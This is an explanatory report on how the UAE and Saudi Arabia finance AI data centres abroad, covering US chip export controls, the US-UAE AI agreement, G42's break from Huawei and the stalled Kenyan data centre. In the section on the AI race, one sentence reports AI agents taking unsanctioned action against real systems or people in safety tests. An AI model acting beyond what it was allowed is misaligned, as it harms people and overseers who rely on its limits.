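# How Gulf States and Other Middle Powers Finance AI Computing Abroad, and What It Does to the AI Race

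## Who pays for AI computing abroad, and why it matters to the AI race

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia invest heavily in computing for artificial intelligence, and some of that money now goes abroad. Since 2024, Gulf funds and companies have announced data centres in Africa, Asia and Europe, including one in Kenya by Microsoft and the Emirati technology company G42. Most of these projects rely on American chips, and the US government decides which chips can be exported to which countries, so it has a say in deals between other countries, such as the UAE and Kenya.

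Governments and researchers watch the deals closely because computing power is one of the few inputs to AI that a state can count, license or shut off; algorithms, for example, are much harder to control in these ways.

### Chips, megawatts, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images on a screen. The American company Nvidia sells the best-known ones, including the H200 and the newer Blackwell family. People in the field call computing power "compute" and measure it in chips, calculations or megawatts of electricity.

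Computing capacity is given here in megawatts because AI chips use so much electricity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia rack as a cabinet a little over two metres tall that holds 72 Blackwell chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts. Racks in other data centres commonly draw about 10 kilowatts. An AI data centre has to bring in that electricity and remove the heat, so the power supply limits how many chips a building can hold. Megawatts are only a rough measure of compute, since newer chips do more work per watt than older ones.

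A site of roughly 100 megawatts (MW) can hold 35,000 Blackwell chips. At 72 chips to a rack, they need about 486 racks. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the power draw of one rack at about 150 kilowatts, so the computers alone need 73 MW. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50 per cent, which brings the whole site to between 87 and 109 MW. At ChinaTalk's price of about $2.6 million a rack, the machines cost about $1.3 billion, excluding the building.

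That is a lot of money for most host countries but modest for the industry. Epoch AI counted 15.7 gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 megawatts) of power for the computers alone across 99 AI data centres, and the largest sites exceeded 1 GW. The yardstick site would add about half a per cent to the 15.7 GW total.

What the chips do matters as much as how many there are. In training, chips process enormous amounts of data and adjust a model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable in the world at its date, takes many thousands of advanced chips that sit close together and constantly exchange results. Inference, which runs the finished model for users, is easy to spread across sites because chips in one country can answer a person's question without waiting for chips in another. The same hardware can do either job, and Epoch AI (2026) cautions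 that a facility may run many workloads at once or split its machines among several users. A site's size therefore limits the training it could host but is weak evidence of what it does on a given day.

Announced money, signed contracts, delivered chips and running computers are four separate things, so an announced size does not mean that the machines exist. Saudi Arabia's planned capacity far exceeds what it has built. Humain, the kingdom's state-backed AI company, plans 3 GW of data centres by 2030 (Abdel Azim, 2026, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*). A report two months earlier put the goal at 1.9 GW of AI computing by the same year (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*), though the two figures may not measure the same thing. In the first quarter of 2026, Saudi Arabia had 467 MW of data centres for all purposes, including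 AI.

### Six roles in one project

It is easy to say that a data centre "belongs to" the UAE or "is American". Usually several parties have a hand in it. Take an invented project, a 100 MW data centre in Namibia:

| Role | What the party does | In the invented project |
|---|---|---|
| Financier | Puts up the money, as a loan or for a share | A state fund in the UAE |
| Owner | Holds title to the building and the machines | A company in Singapore |
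| Chip supplier | Designs and sells the AI chips | A firm in the United States |
| Operator | Runs the site day to day | A cloud company in France |
| Tenant | Rents the capacity and chooses what runs on it | A software company in India |
| Host state | Supplies the land, the grid connection and the law | Namibia |

Each party controls a different part of the arrangement, and whose control matters depends on what goes wrong. If the Indian tenant quietly sublets half its chips to a customer in Shanghai, no machine moves, so Namibian customs officers have nothing to inspect. The rent still reaches the owner in Singapore and the fund in Abu Dhabi. The French operator might notice if its contract and monitoring let it check who the final user is. The American government could block the next shipment of chips, but those already in Namibia would keep working.

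Real projects usually combine some of the roles. *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a signed agreement under which G42 will deploy an AI supercomputer in India with chips from Cerebras, an American firm. *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (The National, 2026) reports that Humain announced a further 84 MW of Nvidia computing in October 2026, including 50 MW for an unnamed US customer. Humain is Saudi, but the chip supplier and the largest tenant in that expansion are both American.

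Whether a project goes ahead often depends on the tenant. Lenders prefer an offtake guarantee, a customer's promise to pay for a fixed amount of capacity each year whether or not it uses it. Without one, the financier takes the risk that customers won't come later.

### Middle powers, and why two of them dominate

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a "middle power" is. Some define it by military and material strength, others by regional influence or by how a state behaves in multilateral bodies. Writers on AI use the term more narrowly. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) applies it to a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has a large enough market, or enough regional influence or regulatory activity, to affect how others deploy their models. It treats France and Canada as boundary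 cases because Mistral and Cohere train models there, but with too little estimated compute to count as frontier developers.

Money matters more than regulation in financing data centres, and a middle power is best understood as a state that has wealth or influence but no leading AI developer. The UAE and Saudi Arabia fit this definition. The UAE has the Falcon family of models and Saudi Arabia has Humain's Arabic-language ALLaM, but neither is at the frontier.

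The two Gulf states dominate the subject because they have what data centres need. *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (Soliman, 2026) lists the region's advantages as capital, energy and a position between Europe, Asia and Africa that shortens the distance data must travel. Their rulers can also commit state money quickly. Other rich countries without a frontier developer invest in AI too. For example, the Japanese firm SoftBank joined an Emirati fund in backing Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, but that money went to the United States.

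### The funds and companies

Most of the Emirati investment vehicles belong to Abu Dhabi, the emirate with most of the country's oil. Mubadala is one of its sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings. It owns part of G42 and still makes AI deals of its own. In September 2026, it was exploring infrastructure investments with the San Francisco company Together AI (Khan, 2026, *Mubadala ties up with US firm Together AI for UAE investment opportunities*).

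G42, founded in 2018, is the UAE's national AI company. Microsoft bought a minority stake for $1.5 billion in 2024. Three of G42's units appear repeatedly in projects at home and abroad. Khazna builds data centres and holds more than 70 per cent of the Emirati market, according to Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* (2025). G42 is its majority owner, and MGX and the American investor Silver Lake became minority shareholders in March 2025, when the telecoms company e& sold its stake (Khazna, 2025). Core42 sells cloud computing and AI services, in particular "sovereign" cloud, which keeps a government's data under its own law. Presight sells data analytics, largely to governments.

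Abu Dhabi conceived the investment company MGX in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026), and created it in March 2024 with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. Its first fund had raised $49 billion by July 2026, and Nagraj (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*, notes interest from institutional and private investors in North America, Asia, Europe and the Gulf. The fund's 14 holdings at about that time included OpenAI and Khazna, and it had also bought into Anthropic. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* gives a partial list of the holdings. Abu Dhabi's financial centre has advertised more than $100 billion of AI capital, but Dina (2026), in *Is Abu Dhabi's $100bn AI capital held or deployed?*, points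 out that the announcement describes the money both as held and as deployed, and that one fund makes up half of it.

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed chairs both MGX and G42 and is also the UAE's national security adviser. Because one official is responsible for both business and security, outsiders have little basis for separating the commercial reasons for an Emirati deal from the strategic ones.

The other two Emirati funders are smaller. The Abu Dhabi Exports Office lends to foreign buyers to purchase from Emirati suppliers, which helps when a host state cannot pay up front. DAMAC, a Dubai property developer with a data-centre arm, is privately owned, so its projects abroad are funded by private Gulf money rather than state money.

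The main financier in Saudi Arabia is the Public Investment Fund (PIF), a sovereign wealth fund of about $900 billion. PIF launched Humain in May 2025 to build data centres, run cloud services and develop models. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (2026) reports that since 1 November 2026 PIF has owned 51 per cent of Humain and the state oil company Aramco 49 per cent. Aramco is due to contribute about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with computing and other digital assets.

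Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, backs an AI company called Qai, which formed a $20 billion venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield in December 2025 for sites in Qatar and selected foreign markets. Kuwait has no comparable national AI company, but its sovereign fund, the Kuwait Investment Authority, joined an infrastructure partnership with MGX, Microsoft and the American asset manager BlackRock in June 2025.

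### What the financiers want

The motive Gulf governments state most openly is income after oil. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Emirati strategists said AI should supply 20 per cent of the country's non-oil economy by 2031. Ammoun (2026), in *Exporting Fossil Fuels Through Cloud Computing*, doubts that this amounts to leaving oil behind. He compares data centres to the Gulf's aluminium smelters, which turn cheap gas-fired electricity into an exportable product, and he expects the Gulf states to host AI without creating much of it.

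The comparison works well for a data centre in Abu Dhabi but badly for one in Kenya or India, where Gulf states cannot supply their own cheap electricity. Abroad, the return has to come from rent, rising share values or customers for Gulf companies. MGX made a $20 billion gain on its Anthropic shares when the company listed on the Nasdaq, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026). Humain will put its planned $10 billion venture fund only into companies that agree to use Saudi data centres for part of their computing or to employ people in the kingdom. State money is also less plentiful than it was. PIF has told its companies to rely less on its money, and Humain is preparing to sell shares to the public.

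The electricity argument understates the case for foreign projects because it leaves out influence. Soliman describes an Emirati aim of exporting compute to Europe, Africa and Asia. A government whose hospitals or tax office run on an Emirati company's machines has a reason to stay on good terms with Abu Dhabi. Some of that influence passes to Washington, though. Soliman says Gulf-run centres with American chips and cloud software would spread American standards to South Asia and parts of Africa.

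The Gulf states also want a firmer tie to the United States, which has long protected them in a bargain involving oil. Soliman sees a second bargain forming, in which they align with American technology and receive chips and investment. He argues that this creates shared interests but doesn't oblige the United States to defend the data centres. If he is right, Gulf rulers who pay for a large American computing presence in the hope of a security guarantee may not get one.

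By ChinaTalk's figures, Huawei's best AI system does nearly twice the computing of Nvidia's 72-chip rack but uses about four times the electricity, so it delivers roughly half the compute per watt. G42 made considerable efforts to keep its American suppliers. It told the CSIS researchers that it had sold its stakes in Chinese technology firms and scrapped $1.7 billion to $2 billion of Chinese hardware, though one of its representatives conceded that much of the equipment had already lost value. The researchers also had doubts about the sales, because the Chinese holdings reportedly went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company under the same national security adviser. In 2025 the US–UAE agreement on AI opened the way to far larger chip imports, and by September 2026 G42 was in preliminary talks to sell a majority stake to American companies. Soliman told Hancock that an American majority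 would help G42 keep its access to chips.

An Emirati project in a third country may also serve this aim, since it lets G42 present itself in Washington as a distributor of American technology. This is an inference from the company's position, and outsiders cannot tell how much this motive matters in any one deal compared with the others.

### The race, and three questions about it

People tend to conflate several meanings of "AI race". The most common is the contest between the United States and China for the strongest models and the widest use of them. CSIS calls the UAE a "swing state" in that contest, a country that both sides court and that does business with both. When the CSIS paper appeared, China was the UAE's largest trading partner, with $82 billion of non-oil trade in 2023 by Emirati figures.

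"AI race" can also refer to the number of contenders. Developers in the United States and China build most frontier models, and a third or fourth country with enough chips and skilled people could change that. The phrase can also refer to the pressure on developers, since one who believes a rival is weeks behind has a reason to shorten testing before releasing a new model. Testing does find problems. Schwab and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which in July 2026 recorded nineteen cases, over ten test runs, of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. More contenders would probably increase the pressure, though it can be intense with only two.

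The effect of Gulf-financed computing on the AI race depends on three questions. One is whether it increases the number of countries and companies that can train frontier models. It will if the new sites let host countries or Gulf companies train such models. If the sites mostly run models that American companies have already trained, they will spread the use of AI but not its development. The size of each site, its tenants and the number of chips actually running there would help answer this question.

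Another is about circumvention. US export rules bar Chinese buyers from many advanced chips, and a data centre in a third country offers two ways around them. Someone can divert the chips by physically moving them to a buyer who isn't allowed to have them. Or a Chinese company can rent time on them remotely, as the Shanghai customer did in the Namibian example. Remote access is harder to police because the hardware stays where the licence requires it to be.

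Computing that crosses borders gives several parties chokepoints, which are supplies or services that one party controls and can withhold from those who depend on them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Arab News that the United States could limit or withdraw chip licences, and that the Gulf states could respond by freezing payments, turning back to Chinese suppliers or even trying to seize the chips. He was speaking of data centres in the Gulf. When the site is in a third country, the host government also has a chokepoint because it controls the electricity.

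## 2022 to 2025: from US chip restrictions to the US-UAE agreement

The United States has controlled the Gulf's access to advanced AI chips since October 2023, when it extended to the region the export controls it had placed on China a year earlier.

### How controls on China reached the Gulf

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the part of the US Commerce Department that issues export licences, restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and some chip-making machinery. American officials feared that China would use the chips to train AI models for weapons design and surveillance. The licence requirement for chips applied to China and Macau, so a buyer in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh could order the same chips without a licence.

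From 17 November 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required a licence to export the most powerful data-centre chips to any destination in three Country Groups, the lists US rules use to classify destinations. Group D:1 covers countries that raise general national security concerns, D:4 those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo, including China. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were both in D:4. Countries that also appeared in A:5 or A:6, the lists of allies and close partners, were exempt.

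Officials would generally approve licence applications for destinations outside D:5 and Macau, but they considered where the buyer's parent company was based as well as the buyer's own address. A Saudi firm could expect approval, but the Riyadh subsidiary of a firm with its headquarters in Shanghai could expect a refusal.

The bureau scored chips by "total processing performance", which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, which was the threshold for the strictest control. Buyers might have got round that limit by using more, smaller chips, so the bureau also restricted data-centre chips that scored at least 1,600 in total and at least 5.92 per square millimetre. A chip that scores 1,600 meets the density threshold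 if its area is about 270 square millimetres or less.

The bureau extended its chip controls beyond China because Chinese companies were already getting round the 2022 restrictions. Some were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries, and some were using them in data centres outside China. The bureau was especially concerned about countries with commercial and research ties to China in AI. The UAE fitted that description, since its leading AI company had built its data centres with Chinese equipment.

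The 2023 rule controlled chip shipments better than the rental of computing. Officials could refuse a shipment to Abu Dhabi or attach conditions about customers to the licence, but they had no general rule on who could rent computing from a foreign data centre. The bureau asked cloud companies for advice on how to check their customers' identities.

### G42 gives up Huawei

By late November 2023, American officials had been pressing G42 in private. The New York Times reported that month that the Biden administration wanted the company to cut its ties with Chinese firms, especially Huawei, the telecoms and chip company that had supplied G42's technology infrastructure. Fortune (2023), summarising the report, noted that G42 was also working with Microsoft and OpenAI.

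G42 gave way within about ten days. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company would replace its Chinese hardware suppliers with American ones. "We cannot work with both sides," he said (Fortune, 2023).

In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Department that G42 still had active relationships with Huawei and Beijing Genomics Institute, a Chinese genetics company, SpaceWar reported. G42 called the claims "unfounded and irresponsible" and denied any link with the Chinese government or military (Cabral, 2024, *Abu Dhabi's G42 dismisses 'unfounded and irresponsible' report on alleged China ties*). It admitted to partnerships with "some" Chinese companies, which it described as normal in the industry.

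Peng also said that G42 had pursued a strategy since 2022 of aligning fully with its American partners and not engaging with Chinese companies. That is hard to reconcile with an announcement in December 2023 that it was only then dropping Chinese suppliers, though old contracts and installed equipment might explain part of the discrepancy. G42's investment arm, 42XFund, also held about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). G42 began to dismantle its Chinese hardware and sell its Chinese investments in 2024.

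On 15 April 2024, Microsoft (2024) announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. As part of the deal, G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The two companies would also expand together in the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa.

Microsoft's announcement did not mention Huawei. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024) cites a Financial Times report that the investment had required negotiation with the Biden administration and that G42 had agreed to remove Huawei hardware from its AI systems. It also cites a Bloomberg report that G42 had reached an understanding with the Commerce Department in 2023 to scale back its presence in China. Two months after the announcement, White House technology adviser Tarun Chhabra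 welcomed the deal because it had pushed out Huawei, Fortune (2024) reported.

The published condition was an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which, despite its name, is a contract between G42 and Microsoft. The companies wrote it in consultation with both governments. It sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and the responsible use of AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Because the parties are companies, Microsoft would presumably be the first to act on a breach, while Washington's own means of pressure was still the chip licence.

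The deal made G42 dependent on American suppliers instead of a Chinese one, and at first G42 benefited. While Biden was president, it obtained licences for some Nvidia chips because of security measures it had designed to satisfy American officials.

### The allegation about Chinese missiles

The American government had another reason for caution, which became public only in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported on US intelligence findings from 2022. The agencies had found that G42 technology had reached Huawei and helped China improve two air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and the PL-17, the newspaper reported. The technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. American officials believed the technology would give Chinese pilots more time to target American fighters in a war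 over Taiwan.

G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory". The Biden administration had considered adding the company to the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which American suppliers generally cannot sell controlled goods without a licence. It never did, and in 2024 it backed Microsoft's investment in G42.

The public evidence for the allegation is thin. It comes from unnamed people describing an intelligence assessment that outsiders cannot read. They left it unclear whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the technology, and the transfer may not have broken any law. *American National Security for Sale*, a 2026 report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee, repeats the allegation but cites the Financial Times for it, so it is not a second source. The assessment may still help explain why some officials kept resisting direct chip sales to G42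 after it gave up Huawei.

### The Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to replace separate decisions about the Gulf and other regions with a single worldwide system. On 13 January 2025 it released the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the rule created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, then relaxed it according to the destination.

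The rule divided countries into three tiers. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the top tier, made up of close US allies, was exempt from licences, while officials would usually approve applications for the middle tier and reject those for the bottom tier, which included China. The middle tier covered most of the world, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Kenya, and its countries faced a limit on the total computing power they could import.

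The bureau set that limit in the same points it had used in 2023. Each middle-tier country had 790 million points for 2025 to 2027, enough for about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023. A Blackwell chip does more than twice the work of an H100, so the allowance came to fewer than 25,000 Blackwells, while a single 100 MW data centre can hold 35,000.

A host country could still have had such a site if the chips belonged to a company that officials had vetted in advance, called a "validated end user". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes two kinds. Companies from the top tier could apply for universal status, while companies from almost anywhere else, including the UAE, could apply for national status in one country at a time. Chips for either kind did not count against the host country's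 limit.

In the hypothetical Namibian project, the Singapore company would have had to apply for approval because it owns the machines. It would also have had to name the French operator if it could not vouch for the site's security alone. Without approval, the 35,000 chips would have exceeded Namibia's limit. These rules would have steered host countries that wanted a large site towards owners that Washington had already approved, and American companies had the easiest route to approval.

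Gibson Dunn expected the concerns behind the rule to keep motivating officials under Donald Trump, and its *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) advised companies to start preparing. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the administration did so because the requirements would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

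The government did not complete a repeal of the rule, although people often describe the decision not to enforce it as one. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the Commerce Department had taken none of the steps needed to withdraw the rule, which therefore remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO also concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that the department should have sent to Congress.

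The change helped some countries more than others. Kenya was in none of the Country Groups that the 2023 controls covered, so exporters could again send advanced chips to a data centre there without a licence, as long as the buyer's parent company was not from China or another embargoed country. For the UAE and Saudi Arabia, the change removed a limit that had never taken effect, but exporters still needed a licence to send any advanced chips there.

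### What the United States and the UAE agreed

Two days later, on 15 May 2025, the US and UAE presented their "AI Acceleration Partnership" while Trump was in Abu Dhabi. Some of its terms appear in official statements, chiefly the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025).

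MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* noted that American officials had not said which chips the campus would use, and that the figure of 500,000 chips a year came from Reuters and other media.

| Term | Content | Published or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Campus | 5 GW of AI data centres on 10 square miles of Abu Dhabi, which G42 will build; work has begun on the first 1 GW | Published by the US Department of Commerce |
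| Use of the computing | For American hyperscalers (very large cloud companies such as Microsoft) and approved cloud providers | Published by the US Department of Commerce |
| Matching investment | The UAE will invest in, build or finance US data centres at least as large and powerful as its own | Published by the White House |
| Security | The UAE will align its national security rules with American ones and guard against diversion | Published by the White House, without details |
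| Chip imports | Up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year | Reported only |
| Division of the chips | 400,000 for American companies and 100,000 for G42 | Reported only |

The reported import plan fits the campus's published capacity of 5 GW. Lennart Heim, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, estimated that 5 GW would support up to 2.5 million chips of an early Blackwell model, Economy Middle East reported. The import plan also comes to 2.5 million chips, at 500,000 a year for the five years that the Senate Banking Democrats say it would last. The campus would hold about 1.75 million of the newer Blackwells, at 35,000 per 100 MW. Either total is far more than any Gulf company had operated.

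Accounts differ on whether the figure of 500,000 chips was a guarantee or a limit. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) called it a guaranteed import quota, while Middle East Eye described it as an upper limit. The Senate Banking Democrats say that the United States "announced" the figure, but they cite a Reuters article based on unnamed sources. Nobody outside the negotiations could hold Washington to a promise of 500,000 chips, and the Commerce Department continued to decide each application separately.

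G42's share is also hard to reconcile with the published terms. The Commerce Department said the computing was for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said American companies would operate the data centres. A hundred thousand chips a year for G42 would be consistent with this only if officials approved G42 as a cloud provider. They had not done so by May 2025, and waiting for approval delayed G42's chips for months.

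The campus is meant partly to serve other countries. The Commerce Department said that nearly half of the world's people live within 3,200 km of the UAE, close enough for quick responses from an AI service. Delhi is within that distance and Nairobi is slightly beyond it. An Indian bank could use an American company's model running in Abu Dhabi without anyone building a data centre in India. A government that wants its data to stay under its own law would still want a local data centre.

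The matching clause requires the UAE to put money into at least 1 GW of capacity in the United States for every 1 GW it builds at home. The wording, "invest in, build, or finance," is loose enough that it could cover a minority share in a project that would have gone ahead anyway. The clause is part of a wider Emirati promise to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

G42 had begun adding computing capacity in the United States before the agreement. Patel and colleagues reported that its Core42 unit was running a 10 MW data centre in Texas and had a 70 MW campus in New York state. If the UAE keeps to the clause as its campus at home grows, the United States will host far more Emirati computing than any other foreign country.

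Supporters argued that the agreement would bring cheap capital and electricity to American AI companies just as data centres at home were running short of power. They also argued that it would commit the Gulf to American technology before China could compete. Patel and colleagues make both points, but they also say that Huawei could not then produce enough AI chips to sell them outside China. This weakens the second argument, because if Abu Dhabi had no Chinese alternative, Washington could have asked for more in return, or moved more slowly, without losing the customer. The case for speed depends on how soon Huawei would have had chips to export, which was uncertain in May 2025.

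### The Saudi deals

The Saudi announcements came two days before the Emirati one. On 13 May the kingdom committed to invest $600 billion in the United States, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025). The newly launched Humain signed its own deals with American suppliers.

Patel and colleagues describe these commercial deals, some of which were firmer than others. Humain ordered 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell model, for delivery from 2026, enough to fill a site of about 50 MW. The order was the first step in a plan for up to 500 MW of Nvidia systems over five years. Humain planned to buy another 500 MW from Nvidia's rival AMD for about $10 billion. It also agreed with Amazon's cloud business on a $5 billion "AI Zone" in the kingdom. Its memorandum with the chip designer Qualcomm was not binding.

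Saudi Arabia had no campus comparable to the Emirati one and no reported annual quota. Saudi money was also to go into US data centres, but through a company's pledge. DataVolt, a Saudi data-centre developer, said it would invest $20 billion.

### Licences and deliveries

The department was slow to grant the licences. In October 2025 it approved exports to the UAE worth billions of dollars, but only for American companies such as Oracle and not for G42, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). G42 said its security measures, including a ban on Chinese nationals working at its data centres, already met or exceeded the licence conditions. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun, had travelled repeatedly to Washington that year to make the case.

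There were several explanations for the delay. The Wall Street Journal had reported that some American officials wanted to cut off G42's direct access to chips. The risk analyst Rachel Ziemba suggested that the administration might be short of time and attention. Money was also a factor, as the October licences followed an Emirati agreement to make reciprocal investments in the United States, though neither side specified the amount.

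On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) compares that with what the companies had wanted.

| Buyer | Number sought | Licensed by the end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 100,000 a year | Up to 35,000 | 35 per cent of one year's request |
| Humain | 600,000 over three years | Up to 35,000 | About 6 per cent |
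| American companies in the UAE | 400,000 a year, as reported | Number not public; worth billions of dollars | Unknown |

Humain's licence covered nearly twice as many chips as its first order from Nvidia, but only a small fraction of what it aimed for. G42's was enough to fill about 100 MW, a tenth of the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus. The American companies' licences may have covered many more chips, but the number is not public, so it is unclear how much of the reported 500,000 a year the United States had approved.

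In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, Soliman accepted that the number was modest but thought the precedent mattered more. Once officials had worked out how to license a Gulf company, they could do it again at a larger scale, and he suggested that East Africa and South Asia could follow the same model. His main complaint was that the department had made the sales conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" without publishing them, so other buyers and operators could not tell how to qualify.

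The approvals also raised a question about the president's private business. Four days before Trump's inauguration, an investment company associated with Sheikh Tahnoun agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company owned by the families of Trump and Steve Witkoff, his Middle East envoy. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee put the initial payment to Trump family entities at $187 million or more. They say the later decisions in the UAE's favour, including the chip licence, raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme.

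The evidence that the payment helped G42 is mainly the order of events, and the report comes from the president's political opponents. G42's treatment complicates the charge. The company waited ten months after the purchase for a licence, American companies went first, and it then received about a third of what it had requested for one year. The payment may still have helped, since outsiders do not know what the department would have done without it.

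The chips arrived later than the licences. Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025. In May 2026, a year after the agreement in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed that a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the UAE, but he did not say how many. Two months later, the United States dropped the licence requirement for G42.

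## 2024 to 2026: Gulf money for data centres in Africa

On 22 May 2024, five weeks after Microsoft bought its stake in the Emirati company G42, the two companies announced their first joint project, a $1 billion digital package for Kenya built around a geothermal-powered data centre. Two and a half years later, nobody has built the data centre. The project stalled over Kenya's limited electricity supply and a dispute about who would carry the financial risk. American chip controls were not the obstacle, since exporters did not need a licence to send advanced chips to Kenya.

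### The plan for Olkaria

The companies set out the plan in a statement on G42's website. Two days later, Microsoft, G42 and Kenya's ministry for the digital economy were due to sign a letter of intent in Washington, where President William Ruto was on a state visit. The American and Emirati governments helped draft the letter. A letter of intent records what the parties hope to agree on and does not normally oblige anyone to build or pay.

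The data centre was to open within 24 months of the "definitive agreements", the binding contracts that usually follow such a letter. Officials later treated May 2026 as the target, which is 24 months after the letter itself. Ruto has since said "we signed the contract", and The Standard's *Ruto's claim on data centre power consumption untrue* names KenGen, the state-controlled power producer, as a party to a 2024 agreement, but no binding contract is public.

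G42 agreed to "lead the arrangement" of the $1 billion, which is a weaker commitment than promising to pay it. Besides the data centre, the money had to cover research on AI in local languages, an innovation lab with training programmes, internet cables, and help for the government with secure cloud services. The companies did not say how much each part would get.

G42 and its partners were to build the campus at KenGen's Green Energy Park in Olkaria, a geothermal field in the Rift Valley. The statement did not name an owner for the building. The building would host Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Microsoft and G42 would design and operate the new cloud region together. The main users would be Kenyan ministries and businesses across East Africa. Kenya promised a "cloud-first" policy to move public bodies' data and computing onto such services.

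Foreign governments could have used the site too. The plan made it part of a "trusted data zone", where data from another country could be stored in Kenya but stay under that country's law. Kenya was to consider using sovereign cloud services from the UAE until the site opened.

Little in the plan suggests that Olkaria would have been used to train large AI models. G42 said it had already begun training an open-source model in Swahili and English, but on its machines in the United States. The companies said the Kenyan site would provide cloud and AI services, which are mostly inference and ordinary computing.

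*A $1 billion Microsoft data center is stalling* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the first phase was to draw about 100 MW, with a long-term target of 1 GW. The announced money would not have covered either size if AI chips filled the site. Blackwell machines cost about $1.3 billion for 100 MW and about $13 billion for 1 GW, excluding buildings. The first phase would therefore have either held mostly cheaper cloud servers or needed much more money than the companies had announced.

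### Half of Kenya

Ruto first raised the electricity problem in public in November 2025, when he spoke to Kenyans living in Doha. He said he had learned only after the Washington trip that one data centre needed 1,000 MW. In April 2026 he told local leaders in Nairobi that switching on the data centre "would have meant switching off half of Kenya" (Wanjala, 2026, *Why Kenya must raise power output to 10,000MW*).

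The official figures come from the Energy and Petroleum Regulatory Authority (EPRA). Its *Biannual Energy & Petroleum Statistics Report Financial Year 2025/2026* (2026) records a peak demand of 2,439 MW on 3 December 2025. The table compares the two phases of the project with that peak and with three other measures of the grid. The last row doubles EPRA's total for July to December 2025 to estimate a full year, and assumes the site draws full power throughout.

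| Kenya's grid | Amount | 100 MW site | 1 GW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | 2,439 MW | 4% | 41% |
| Installed capacity, including imports | 3,193 MW | 3% | 31% |
| Installed geothermal capacity | 940 MW | 11% | 106% |
| Electricity supplied in a year | about 15,600 GWh | 6% | 56% |

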